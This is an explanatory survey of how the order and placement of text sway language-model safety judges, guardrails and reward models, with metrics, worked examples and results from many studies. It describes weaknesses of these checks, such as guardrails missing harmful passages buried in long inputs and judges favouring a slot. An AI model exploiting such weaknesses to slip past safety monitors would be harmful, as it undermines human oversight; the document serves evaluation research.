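# Order and placement effects in language model safety judgments and evaluations

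## What order and placement effects are, and how they are measured

Language models now do much of the checking of other language models, including deciding which requests to refuse, which of two answers is better or safer, and how much reward an answer earns in training. An order effect is a change in such a decision caused only by the sequence in which the same items appear. A placement effect is a change caused only by where a given text appears in the input.

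*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives a clear example. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, compared two answers to a question about business etiquette in Japan, one from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and one from Vicuna-13B, a small open model. When the GPT-3.5 answer came first, GPT-4 picked it as the more detailed one, citing its advice on dress code and language. When the order was swapped, GPT-4 picked Vicuna's answer as the more detailed one, citing its advice on titles and eye contact. Each explanation is plausible on its own, so only someone who ran both orders would notice a problem.

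Etiquette is not a safety question, and most of the measures below come from work on general quality or correctness. The same mechanics apply to safety judgments, though, because a model asked which of two answers is safer also reads one of them first.

### How each kind of system reaches a decision

A judge is a language model that grades or compares the outputs of other models. In pairwise judging, its prompt contains instructions, the user's question and two answers, one after the other, under headings such as "Assistant A" and "Assistant B". The judge writes a short comparison and ends with a letter. The template from Zheng and colleagues allows A, B, or C for a tie, and instructs the judge to ignore the order of the answers. Even with that instruction, swapping the answers changes the sequence from which the model computes each next token (a word or piece of a word). A judge can also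 grade one answer alone, say from 1 to 10. There is then no pair to swap, but the scoring instructions still list their criteria in some order.

A guardrail is a separate model that labels inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. It reads one text and has no rival text to compare it with. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, a study of safety itself, write out the last step. At the end of the prompt the guardrail gives every possible next token a score, called a logit $\ell$, and the label depends on

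$$\text{margin} = \ell(\text{unsafe}) - \ell(\text{safe}).$$

A positive margin means "unsafe". Placing the same harmful paragraph at the start, middle or end of a long document can shift the margin.

A chat model refuses by writing, token by token, a reply that declines the request. It doesn't produce a separate label, so researchers classify the replies afterwards and report a refusal rate, the share of requests the model declines. Order effects come from how the rest of the prompt is arranged, including system instructions, pasted documents, examples and earlier turns of the conversation.

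A scalar reward model gives one response at a time a number, which then serves to train another model. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The usual training objective, as Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, set it out, takes pairs in which people preferred $y_a$ to $y_b$ and minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_a) - r(x,y_b)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training uses pairs, but each response goes through the model separately, so there is no "first answer" for the model to favour. Order can still get in from inside the text. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, test for this by moving the answer among options A to D of a multiple-choice question, or to different places within a paragraph.

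A generative reward model writes out a verdict, often after comparing two responses in one prompt. As far as order is concerned it is a judge. Wang and colleagues score a new response $y'$ by setting it against a reference response $y_{\text{ref}}$ in both orders:

$$r(x,y') = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\pi(\text{A} \mid c,x,y',y_{\text{ref}}) + \pi(\text{B} \mid c,x,y_{\text{ref}},y')\big].$$

Here $c$ is the instruction and $\pi$ is the probability of the next token. The letter changes between the two terms because the response switches position. This is an example of counterbalancing, in which every item appears equally often in every position so that position effects cancel on average.

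### Slot, label, distance and length

The etiquette example doesn't show what GPT-4 was reacting to. The winning answer came first each time, which also put it further from the end of the prompt than the other answer. Names can matter too, since the default template from Zheng and colleagues puts whichever answer comes first under the heading "Assistant A".

An item's slot is its place in the sequence, and its label is the name or letter attached to it. Strictly, position bias is a systematic preference for whatever is in a certain slot. Primacy is a preference for the first item, and recency is a preference for the last. An ordinary swap of two answers keeps each label with its slot, so it can't distinguish a preference for the first answer from a preference for the letter A. Moving the label with the answer is worse, because a judge that always wrote "A" would then choose the same answer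 in both orders and look perfectly consistent.

One way to separate label effects from position effects is to rename the assistants and see whether the bias follows the name, as Zheng and colleagues did. For multiple-choice questions, *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) uses two designs. One shuffles the letters, so that the options might be labelled B, D, A, C and any letter can appear in any position. The other removes the letters and has the model give the content of its choice, so any remaining bias comes from position. Both designs have drawbacks. Shuffled letters make the prompt look odd, which may hurt the model's answers for other reasons. Removing the letters means reading the choice differently (for open models, by comparing the probability of each option's text, adjusted for its length). *When Benchmarks are Targets*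 (2024) treats a simpler design, shuffling whole options together with their symbols, as inconclusive. It replaces the letters with rare symbols that have no natural order and shuffles those symbols.

Distance is the amount of text between an item and the instruction or question that bears on it, and length is the total amount of text. Padding usually increases both, which makes it impossible to tell which one hurt performance. For example, *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions* (2025) lengthens the passage in a question-answering task and offers the growing gap between instruction and question as a possible explanation. The design can't confirm that explanation because the total length increased too.

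Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, show how to separate the effects of distraction, distance and input length, using mathematics, question answering and coding tasks. Their basic layout puts the evidence first, then filler, then the question. Replacing the filler with whitespace removes most of the distraction. Masking the filler, so that the model cannot attend to it, leaves only the extra distance between the evidence and the question. Putting the evidence directly before the question removes that distance but keeps the input long.

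Researchers can also vary placement and length together. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, put the relevant text first, in the middle or last at each of seven input lengths. They express length as a fraction of the context window, the most text a model can take in at once, because 8,000 tokens fill one model's window but take up only a small part of another's.

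Dilution also complicates harm detection. It is the decrease in the harmful share of an input as harmless text is added around a harmful passage. A 200-word harmful passage placed a quarter of the way into a 2,000-word input makes up 10% of the text, but at the same relative depth in a 20,000-word input, it makes up 1%. Chen and colleagues vary depth in five steps and length in eight, up to 32,768 words. They then build a second set of inputs in which the harmful passage repeats until it fills the entire text, so length still grows but the harmful share stays at 100%. This second set can't measure the effect of placement, because the passage appears throughout the input.

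### The measures

A swap test runs the same comparison twice with the two responses in opposite order. Before counting anything, the experimenter has to translate each letter back into the response it stood for. If the judge writes "A" both times, it has chosen two different responses. "A" followed by "B" is the consistent result. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, write $c_{AB}$ and $c_{BA}$ for the response chosen in each order, after this translation. Over $n$ pairs, position consistency is the share for which the two agree:

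$$\text{PC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[c_{AB}^{(i)} = c_{BA}^{(i)}\big].$$

The bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The flip rate that Shaik and colleagues report is $1 - \text{PC}$. A judge that picked at random and could not declare a tie would score 50%, so a consistency of 70% is only 20 points above chance. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, extend the measure to longer lists by rotating every candidate through every slot and requiring the same winner each time. With three candidates, a random judge would meet that requirement one time in nine, so figures for pairs and for lists are not directly comparable.

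Consistency counts flips without giving their direction. For that, let $N_1$ be the number of pairs in which the first slot wins in both orders and $N_2$ the number in which the second slot does. The net preference for the first slot is

$$\text{net} = \frac{N_1 - N_2}{n},$$

positive for primacy and negative for recency. Where the judge may declare ties, Shi and colleagues also count a pair as primacy if the first slot wins in one order and the other order gives a tie.

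Published versions of this number differ in scale and sign. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports $|P(\text{first slot wins}) - 0.5|$ over both orders. This is half the size of the net preference when there are no ties, and it omits the direction. The "preference fairness" score of Shi and colleagues weights each count by its share of the inconsistent pairs, but the weights cancel. Before rescaling, the score equals $N_2 - N_1$, so negative values mean primacy.

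A test of placement may have no pair of items to swap. Veseli and colleagues measure the strength of primacy as accuracy with the relevant text first minus accuracy with it in the middle, and the strength of recency as accuracy with it last minus accuracy with it in the middle. The same subtraction works for a refusal rate or for unsafe recall, which is the share of truly unsafe items that a detector labels unsafe.

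Some verdicts would change with no swap at all. Temperature is the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token, and at zero it takes the most probable one every time. That still doesn't guarantee identical verdicts from a cloud service. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, lists the suspected reasons, among them rounding in arithmetic that depends on how the server groups requests. A swap test therefore needs a control in which the same pair goes to the judge again in the same order. If a pair gets $R$ runs, Ayyagari's rerun flip rate is the fraction of all pairs of runs that disagree,

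$$F_i = \frac{\text{number of disagreeing pairs of runs}}{R(R-1)/2},$$

averaged over items. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, uses the simpler $1 - \max(n_A, n_B, n_{\text{tie}})/N$, the share of $N$ runs that depart from the most common verdict. The two can differ a lot. If eight runs out of ten favour one answer and two favour the other, Yagubyan's rate is 20%, while Ayyagari's is 16 out of 45, or 36%.

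Ayyagari's version is the right noise floor for a swap test, because a swap test also compares two runs. If order made no difference, the swap flip rate and the rerun flip rate would match apart from sampling error. But a low rerun flip rate does not show that a judge is unbiased. As Norman and colleagues point out, a judge that always chose the first slot would make the same choice on every rerun and have the largest possible position bias.

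### A worked example

Suppose a judge compares models A and B on 100 questions, in both orders, with no ties allowed. The numbers are invented.

| Result over the two orders | Pairs | Winner when A comes first | Winner when A comes second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A wins both times | 35 | A | A |
| Model B wins both times | 35 | B | B |
| The first slot wins both times | 22 | A | B |
| The second slot wins both times | 8 | B | A |

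Consistency is 70%. If model A always comes first, it wins 35 + 22 = 57 comparisons, and if it always comes second, it wins 35 + 8 = 43. When the order is counterbalanced, it wins 100 of 200, or 50%. An evaluator who fixed the order would report a 14-point lead for whichever model came first, and the write-up might not mention the order.

The net preference is (22 − 8)/100, or 14 percentage points, which equals the gap between 57% and 43%. The two are equal in any such table without ties. For the same judge, Norman and colleagues' measure would be 0.07 and Shi and colleagues' rescaled score would be −0.14.

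If the 30 flips had split evenly, with 15 favoring each position, consistency would still be 70%, but model A would score 50% in either order. A fixed order therefore distorts the overall score when flips favor one position more than the other, while a flip in either direction makes that individual verdict unreliable. Counterbalancing corrects the overall score but doesn't make the 30 flipped verdicts more reliable. Some of them may be near-ties, where the judge has little or no preference between the two responses.

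How many of the 30 flips order explains depends on the noise floor, which is the number of pairs that change on a plain rerun. If 5 of the 100 pairs changed on a rerun, order would account for most of the flips, and if 25 did, it would account for few. Separately, if each flip were equally likely to go to either slot, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 8 would occur about 16 times in a thousand.

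### What each kind of study can isolate

Swap tests of judges, which began on a large scale in 2023, isolate the effect of order by reversing two answers and keeping the rest of the prompt fixed. A plain swap can't separate the effect of an answer's position from that of its label. Experiments that reorder the options in moral dilemmas, multiple-choice safety tests and scoring rubrics can separate the two if the experimenter also changes the letters. Placement experiments move a request or a harmful passage within the surrounding text and measure the refusal rate or the recall of unsafe content. They isolate the effect of placement only if the text's length and the proportion of harmful content stay fixed.

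Tests of reward models show whether order changes the score or verdict used to train another model. Researchers who analyze model internals look for the parts of the network responsible for the effect. They need to intervene on those parts, because a correlation with the verdict doesn't show that the model uses them. Statistical models of judges include separate terms for position and quality, so researchers can estimate position bias across many comparisons even when no pair was judged in both orders.

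## Swap tests of judges that compare two responses

To find out how often reversals like the one in the etiquette example happen, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each of the 80 opening questions of MT-Bench twice, with some randomness. MT-Bench is their set of open-ended questions on writing, mathematics, coding and similar tasks. Three judges then compared the two answers in both orders. Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, gave consistent verdicts on 23.8% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and GPT-4 on 65.0%. A judge that picked at random among A, B and a tie would be consistent on 33%. Claude-v1 fell below that because it favored whichever answer came first on 75% of pairs and whichever came second on none. GPT-4 favored the first on 30% and the second on 5%.

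Much of Claude-v1's preference was for the name "Assistant A". When Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants in the prompt, its consistency rose to 56.2%. Where its verdict still changed with the order, it mostly favored the second answer (28.7% of pairs, against 11.2% for the first). Renaming barely changed GPT-4's results, so the name doesn't explain GPT-4's preference.

This test was hard because both answers came from the same model, and Zheng and colleagues note that even people sometimes couldn't tell them apart. When the two answers were identical, though, the judges always declared a tie.

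### Judging which answer is safer

The MT-Bench questions have little to do with safety. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) report what they describe as the first measurement of position bias in safety judgments. Both work at Cohere, which makes two of the 11 judges they tested. Safety annotators wrote 576 prompts, and five chat models answered them, producing 2,303 pairs of answers. Half of the pairs (1,152) concern child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The rest cover sexually explicit content (484), toxicity (428), misinformation (131) and self-harm (108). Three people labeled which answer in each pair was safer, except for the CSAM pairs, which two outside specialists labeled.

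Each judge's prompt contained a short instruction, two solved examples and then the pair to judge, under the headings "Output (a)" and "Output (b)". The judges ran at temperature zero and had to reply with only "Output (a)", "Output (b)" or "Tie".

In tie detection, one of the study's two tests, the judge compares an answer with a copy of itself. To test features other than position, the researchers change the copy in a way irrelevant to safety, such as adding a fake citation or an apology at the start. To test position, they leave the copy identical. Swapping identical answers doesn't change the prompt, so any verdict other than a tie shows a preference for a slot or its label. The score is the percentage of wins for the first slot minus the percentage for the second. A score of zero can mean that the judge always declared a tie or that it chose each slot equally often.

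The win-rate test is closer to how people use safety judges. The judge compares answers from two models, and its verdicts add up to a win rate for each model. The researchers alter all of one model's answers, or move them to the other slot, and record how far that model's win rate changes. They do this for each model in turn and average the results. When they move the answers, the result is the same kind of quantity as the gap between 57% and 43% in the earlier worked example.

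In the table, positive numbers mean a preference for the first slot and negative numbers a preference for the second.

| Judge | Identical copies (net, points) | Win-rate shift (points) | Votes changed on rerun | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | +9 | +18 | 4.2% | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B | +64 | +4 | 0.3% | 66% |
| Command R Plus | 0 | +13 | 0.7% | 62% |
| Command R | −36 | 0 | 1.6% | 62% |
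| Mistral Large | 0 | −12 | 0.5% | 68% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | +1 | −1 | 0.0% | 65% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | −1 | −16 | 0.1% | 70% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −11 | −29 | 0.9% | 66% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | +5 | −4 | 5.7% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | −15 | 3.1% | 68% |
| GPT-4o mini | +1 | −23 | 1.6% | 69% |

For seven of the 11 judges, response order changed the safety win rate by at least 12 points. With Claude 3 Haiku as the judge, a model's safety win rate would be 29 points higher if its answers always came second than if they always came first. The paper's text gives the range as 4 to 30%, but its table shows smaller changes for Mixtral (1 point) and Command R (0).

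These shifts, even GPT-4 Turbo's 4 points, are much larger than the variation between repeated runs. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant repeated the same comparisons, up to 5.7% of individual votes changed, but no win rate moved by more than 0.6 points.

Here, six judges clearly favor the second answer and three the first, whereas in 2023 all three judges favored the first under the default prompt. The prompt may have contributed to the preference for the second answer. Its two solved examples have the answers "Output (b)" and "Tie", and in neither is "Output (a)" safer. A language model that imitates its examples would lean toward (b) for that reason alone. Reversing the first example would easily test this. As in any plain swap, the preference could also be for the label rather than the position.

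A win-rate shift is a net figure, so Command R's score of zero doesn't show that its individual verdicts would survive a swap.

The two tests identify different judges as having a problem. Llama 3 8B strongly preferred the first of two identical answers, but its win rates moved by only 4 points. GPT-4o mini showed almost no preference between identical answers, yet its win rates moved by 23 points. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest that identical texts are easy to recognize. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) found the same pattern in newer judges, which declared a tie every time in controls with two identical plain answers but were affected by order when only one answer displayed citations. Showing a judge the same answer twice is an easy check, but passing it is weak evidence of how the judge handles real pairs.

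Order was also the strongest of the five influences in the win-rate test. The average absolute shift across judges was about 12 points for order and 8 for an added apology. Rewriting an answer to be longer never moved a win rate by more than 2 points.

Agreement with human labels, the usual reason for trusting a judge, didn't reveal the order effect. Overall agreement ranged from 62% to 71%. It was highest for CSAM (66% to 78%) and below 60% for every judge on self-harm. Llama 3 70B agreed with people most often but still had an 18-point shift. Mixtral and Claude 3 Haiku had almost the same agreement, 65% and 66%, but shifts of 1 and 29 points. Part of the reason is that the researchers averaged agreement across both orders, so a preference for one slot can't be identified from the average. Model size didn't consistently predict the shift either. The smaller model had the smaller shift in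 the Llama, Command and Mistral families, and the larger shift in the Claude and GPT-4 families.

### Juries of safety judges

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant then combined judges into juries that decide by majority vote. One jury contained the larger model from each family and another contained the smaller ones. They picked a third, "Strong" jury by hand, choosing Command R Plus for its robustness, and Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B for their agreement with people and their opposite position biases (−16 and +18).

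The Strong jury did best of the three in both tests. It was far less sensitive to position and apologies than most single judges, though some sensitivity remained. Its agreement with human labels was 70%, about the same as the best single judges, the large-model jury (71%) and the small-model jury (70%).

The researchers chose the jury's members after seeing their biases, then tested the jury on the same kind of comparisons. Opposite biases cancel only if they stay opposite on new material, and the next study gives reason to doubt that they will.

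### Judge, answers and task

The largest study of what makes a judge inconsistent looked at judgments of general quality. Shi and colleagues collected judgments from 15 judges, over 150,000 according to the abstract and more than 100,000 according to the body of the paper. The judges compared answers from about 40 models on MT-Bench and on DevBench, a set of software development tasks. In most comparisons, one answer was a fixed baseline, which came from Vicuna-13B on MT-Bench and from a human on DevBench.

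On MT-Bench, position consistency ranged from 57% for Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.0 Pro to 82% for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On DevBench, it was 23% for Claude 3 Haiku and 89% for Llama 3.3 70B.

Shi and colleagues ran a sample of the comparisons three times to check that the flips weren't just randomness. On MT-Bench, 97% of GPT-4's runs and 89% of Claude 3 Haiku's matched the most common verdict. A swap test compares two runs, so the relevant noise rate is how often two runs of the same comparison disagree, which works out to roughly 6% for GPT-4 and 22% for Claude 3 Haiku. Swapping the order flipped 18% of GPT-4's verdicts and 43% of Claude 3 Haiku's. Order clearly matters for both, but noise could account for as much as half of Claude 3 Haiku's flips.

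The study sorts possible causes into three levels: the judge, the candidates (the models whose answers are being compared) and the task. In a regression, all three helped predict consistency. The length of the question, the answers or the whole prompt had very little influence. The strongest pattern was at the candidate level, where judges were more consistent when the two answers differed more in quality.

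That last result is partly built into the arithmetic. Shi and colleagues have no outside measure of quality, so they use the judges' own verdicts. Let $w$ be the share of pairs that a model wins in both orders, $l$ the share it loses in both and $i$ the share that flip, and leave out ties for simplicity. A flip counts as half a win, so the model's win rate is $w + i/2$. Its distance from one half is

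$$\delta = \left|\,w + \tfrac{i}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| = \frac{|w-l|}{2} \le \frac{w+l}{2} = \frac{\text{PC}}{2}.$$

A measured quality gap of 0.4 guarantees at least 80% consistency for any judge. It is plausible that closer answers cause more flips, but showing this requires measuring the gap independently of the judge's verdicts.

The direction of a judge's position preference also changed with the task. GPT-4 had almost no preference on MT-Bench and mildly favored the first answer on DevBench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was nearly neutral on MT-Bench and clearly favored the second answer on DevBench. GPT-4o favored the first answer on both, but favored the second by 15 points in the safety study above. That study also used different prompts, so its focus on safety may not explain the reversal. Still, a safety team can't assume that a judge's bias on a general benchmark will carry over to safety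 judgments, and a jury whose biases cancel out on one task may favor one position on another.

### When the answers are closer in quality

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) vary how close the compared answers are in quality. Their test suite, SAGE, has 650 questions with six answers each, or 15 pairs per question, and the judge sees every pair in both orders. In the easy version, the six answers come from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, they all come from one capable model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. A separate reward model scored each answer individually and confirmed that the answers in the hard version were closer in quality.

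In a pilot with 1,120 pairs, inconsistency was 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. All three are small models, so these results are weak evidence about strong judges. The main experiment covers 13 judges. The most consistent, Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed its verdict on 7.2% of easy pairs and 25.0% of hard ones. GPT-5-Chat changed its verdict on 14.3% and 43.6%, respectively. Every judge was less consistent on the hard pairs, which supports the quality-gap explanation without the circularity in Shi and colleagues' measure.

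SAGE reports results for safety questions separately. Inconsistency on these questions ranged from 9.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 33.7% for Claude 3 Haiku on the easy version, and from 22.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 58.1% for Llama 3.1 8B on the hard version. On the easy version, 10 of the 13 judges were slightly more inconsistent on safety questions than they were overall, while on the hard version 10 of the 13 were less inconsistent. These results show no sign that safety questions as a class are more sensitive to order. However, SAGE's judges decide which answer is superior, which is a different task from deciding which is safer.

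SAGE also leaves one thing mixed together. It runs each order once at the default temperature, so its inconsistency rate includes ordinary randomness.

Yagubyan's study measured that randomness by having GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini compare the same two answers 50 times on each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the most common one. The rate averaged 2.9% on about half of the tasks and 23.6% on the others. At temperature zero, it fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. The only tasks related to safety were two ethics questions, too few to support conclusions about safety judgments.

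Yagubyan's study is weaker as evidence about order. Each of the 50 runs used a random order, so the 13.6% may include order effects. Yagubyan also reports that GPT-4o mini favored the response in first position on 72% of tasks. However, "Response A" always came from GPT-4o mini and "Response B" from GPT-4o, and Yagubyan acknowledges that a preference for its own family's answers could explain part of the result. A swap test on the same pairs, with each order counted separately, would have distinguished that preference from an order effect.

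### Judges released in 2026

Newer judges are more consistent on average, though they vary a lot. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges in spring 2026, at temperature zero and with built-in reasoning suppressed. On MT-Bench, the net preference for one slot (twice their published position bias figure) was under 1 point for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, 17 points for GPT-5.4 and 38 points for the small Qwen 3 8B. Qwen 3 8B also gave nearly identical verdicts when rerun, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992.

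For the 16 judges with flip rates, the median was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set where one answer is objectively correct. Llama 3.3 70B's flip rate rose from 8% to 25%, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less on the harder set.

The most recent results are from Han and Kim's *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (November 2026). Five judges compared 4,000 pairs of answers in both orders. The pairs came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The researchers then repeated the procedure twice more on about 500 pairs. The last column of the table gives Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the users' votes beyond what chance would produce (0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

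| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Same combined verdict in all three repeats | Agreement with voters (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.4% | 86.8% | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.6% | 84.5% | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 85.8% | 100% | 0.30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.0% | 94.2% | 0.27 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78.5% | 80.7% | 0.05 |

Even the best judge changed its verdict on about one pair in ten when the order was swapped. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, these changes must be almost entirely due to order, because its combined verdicts never changed on a repeat. For Claude Opus 5.5, noise probably explains part of the 10.6%. One column can't simply be subtracted from the other, because one compares two calls to the judge and the other compares three rounds of two calls each. GPT-6 Luna also ran with reasoning off, while the two larger Claude models used a little reasoning.

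These pairs were also relatively easy, since the answers came from different systems and Han and Kim kept only pairs where the user had picked a winner. On other material, models of the same generation or slightly older did worse. In *mimeo* (2026), a study of whether instructions compiled from experts' public writing help AI agents, position consistency ranged from 54% to 88% for Claude Opus 5, 54% to 79% for GPT-5.6 Terra Pro and 60% to 93% for Grok 4.6, depending on the task and the question. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising inside chatbot answers, found that swapping the responses changed 21% to 32% of verdicts on average for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4.6 was near 30%, although Norman and colleagues had measured almost no net bias for it on MT-Bench. The tasks differ, and flips in opposite directions can cancel out in a net figure.

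When swapping the order changes a judge's choice, some judges almost always favor the same slot. *BayesJudge* (2026) counts how often judges comparing summaries of news articles chose the same slot in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second slot both times on 794 pairs and the first slot both times on one. GPT-4o mini chose the second on 273 pairs and the first on 27, and DeepSeek V4 Flash chose the second on 68 and the first on 38. GPT-4o mini also favored the second answer in the safety study.

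Order sometimes hardly affects the conclusion. *AgentLens* (2026) had a judge review the work of coding agents side by side. In a comparison of Claude Opus with the weaker Claude Haiku, the direction of the difference on all five metrics stayed the same after the order was swapped. This fits the pattern in SAGE, because the difference in quality was large. Keeping the same overall direction is also a weaker requirement than consistency on each pair.

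None of these 2026 studies tested judges on which of two answers is safer. The best measurements for that question are still from *Safer or Luckier?*, whose judges all date from 2024 or earlier. Given the trend on general quality, smaller effects from current judges on safety pairs would be a reasonable expectation, but it is still a guess because the effects depend heavily on the task.

### Which of the two verdicts was right

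If swapping two responses changes a judge's verdict more often than a plain rerun does, the order of the responses or the labels attached to their positions caused the difference. Showing this requires no human labels. However, when one response is safer and the judge picks a different one in each order, exactly one verdict is correct, and the test does not show which. The judge may also have found the two responses nearly equal.

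A consistent verdict can be wrong too. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant gave GPT-4 Turbo pairs of answers that were identical except that one began with an apology. Averaged over both orders, the apologetic answer's wins exceeded its losses by 97 percentage points. It therefore won at least 97% of comparisons, which means that it won in both orders on at least 94% of pairs. A swap test would rate this judge as almost perfectly consistent on these pairs, but nearly all of its verdicts were wrong because the two answers were equally safe.

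Raising consistency doesn't necessarily fix this. Zheng and colleagues increased GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5% by adding three solved examples to the prompt, but warned that higher consistency might not mean higher accuracy. Han and Kim found that Claude Opus 5.5 was the most consistent judge but agreed with voters less than Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 did. They note that votes record what users liked, so the lower agreement doesn't prove that Opus 5.5 was less correct.

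Determining which verdict is right requires a label from outside the judge, and people also disagree. Feng and colleagues had 20 graduate students compare answers from SAGE, with each order shown to different students. Their verdicts conflicted on 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones, but these rates combine order effects with ordinary differences of opinion. Human labels are much more consistent on some safety questions. The two specialists who labeled the CSAM pairs for Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant agreed 97% of the time, so a researcher could use their labels to check which of two conflicting verdicts was correct.

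## Whether a flipped verdict shows bias or a near-tie

If a judge's verdict changes with the order of the answers and no outside label settles which answer is better, the change has two possible explanations. The model may value both answers equally and fall back on position because it still has to choose a letter. In that case, the flip carries little information about the model's values, and counting the pair as a tie loses nothing. Or the model may prefer one answer, but position overrides that preference. A safety judge with this problem would pick the less safe answer whenever it appeared in the favored position.

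A simple model makes the difference precise. Suppose a model gives two options the values $u_a$ and $u_b$, and the first slot adds a bonus $\delta$ to whatever occupies it. Without randomness, the first slot wins in both orders when

$$|u_a - u_b| < \delta.$$

Indifference means the gap on the left is zero, while an overridden preference means it is above zero but smaller than $\delta$. In both cases, flips happen in close pairs and disappear as the gap grows. So the finding by Shi and colleagues, among others, that flips are more common between answers of similar quality doesn't favor either reading. The important quantity is the size of $\delta$ relative to the differences a judge is supposed to detect.

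### The case for indifference

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models have coherent preferences about the world. Their prompts describe two outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and allow only "A" or "B" as a reply. They used 500 outcomes and 23 models, and asked each question in both orders. They then fitted a utility model, which gives each outcome $x$ an average value $\mu_x$ and a variance $v_x$:

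$$P(x \text{ beats } y) = \Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{v_x+v_y}}.$$

Here $z$ is the gap in average value, scaled by how much the two values vary, and $\Phi$ converts $z$ into the probability of choosing $x$. The formula has no term for position.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that models have learned to answer "always A" or "always B" to express indifference. In their example, GPT-4o chooses between a car and a sum of money. At $10,000 it takes the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it takes the car in both. At $3,000, where the two options are close in value, it answers "A" in both orders.

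The researchers' main evidence is that averaging over both orders makes the utility model much better at predicting choices it wasn't fitted to, across a wide range of models. If a model always answers "A", testing a single order makes it look as if the model firmly prefers whichever outcome the researchers put first. Averaging over both orders gives a 50–50 split, which correctly describes a model that values the two outcomes equally.

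Larger models also choose the same outcome in both orders more often, though some order effects remain. In a small sample of low-confidence pairs, GPT-4o often favored "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favored "B". The indifference hypothesis predicts a consistent default letter, but "A" always came first here, so the default could be a letter or a position.

Other studies confirm that forced choices can hide indifference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" when stating their preferences. Individual models chose one of these answers 48% to 100% of the time, though "Depends" doesn't necessarily mean the options are equal.

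*Utility Engineering* reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) re-examined this result in *Randomness, Not Representation*. When they let a model say that it was indifferent between lives in different countries, the ranking of countries did not replicate. This supports the idea that forced choices conceal indifference, and it weakens the original study's claims about values. The original ranking came from choices averaged over both orders, so counterbalancing had not removed the effect of forcing a choice.

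### What else could improve the predictions

Averaging over both orders helps whenever position influences choices, even if the model also has a preference between the options. The utility model can't represent a position effect, so the effect adds error, and averaging cancels the direction of that error whatever its cause.

Averaging doesn't recover the original preference, however. Suppose that the model picks the first option with probability $\sigma(d+\beta)$, where $d$ is the first option's advantage in value, $\beta$ is the position effect and $\sigma$ is the same squeezing function as in the reward-model formula. Averaged over both orders, the better option wins with probability

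$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\sigma(d+\beta)+\sigma(d-\beta)\big].$$

With $d=1$ and no position effect, it wins 73% of the time. With $\beta=4$, it wins 52%. A clear preference now looks like near-indifference.

*OSCAR* (2026), a method for correcting rankings made by AI judges, quantifies this distortion. For options of nearly equal quality, omitting the position term multiplies the judge's estimated sensitivity to quality by $1-D^2$. In the model above, $D$ is the net preference for the first slot when the options are equally good. In a simulation, the estimated sensitivity fell from 1 to 0.08 as the position effect rose from 0 to 4, although the simulated judge's actual sensitivity did not change. Adding a position term brought the estimate back to 1.

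Better predictions after averaging therefore show that the order effect obscured a more consistent pattern of choices, but not that the model valued the options in each flipped pair equally.

The car example has the same gap. Suppose GPT-4o also answered "A" in both orders at $3,500. If "always A" meant indifference, the model would value the car at both $3,000 and $3,500, so it would have to be indifferent between the two sums. A model that reliably takes the larger sum can't be indifferent in both cases. The range of amounts over which the model answers "A" in both orders would thus measure the strength of the position effect in dollars. The published example gives only one amount in that range, so the range could be narrow or cover most of the distance from $1,000 to $10,000.

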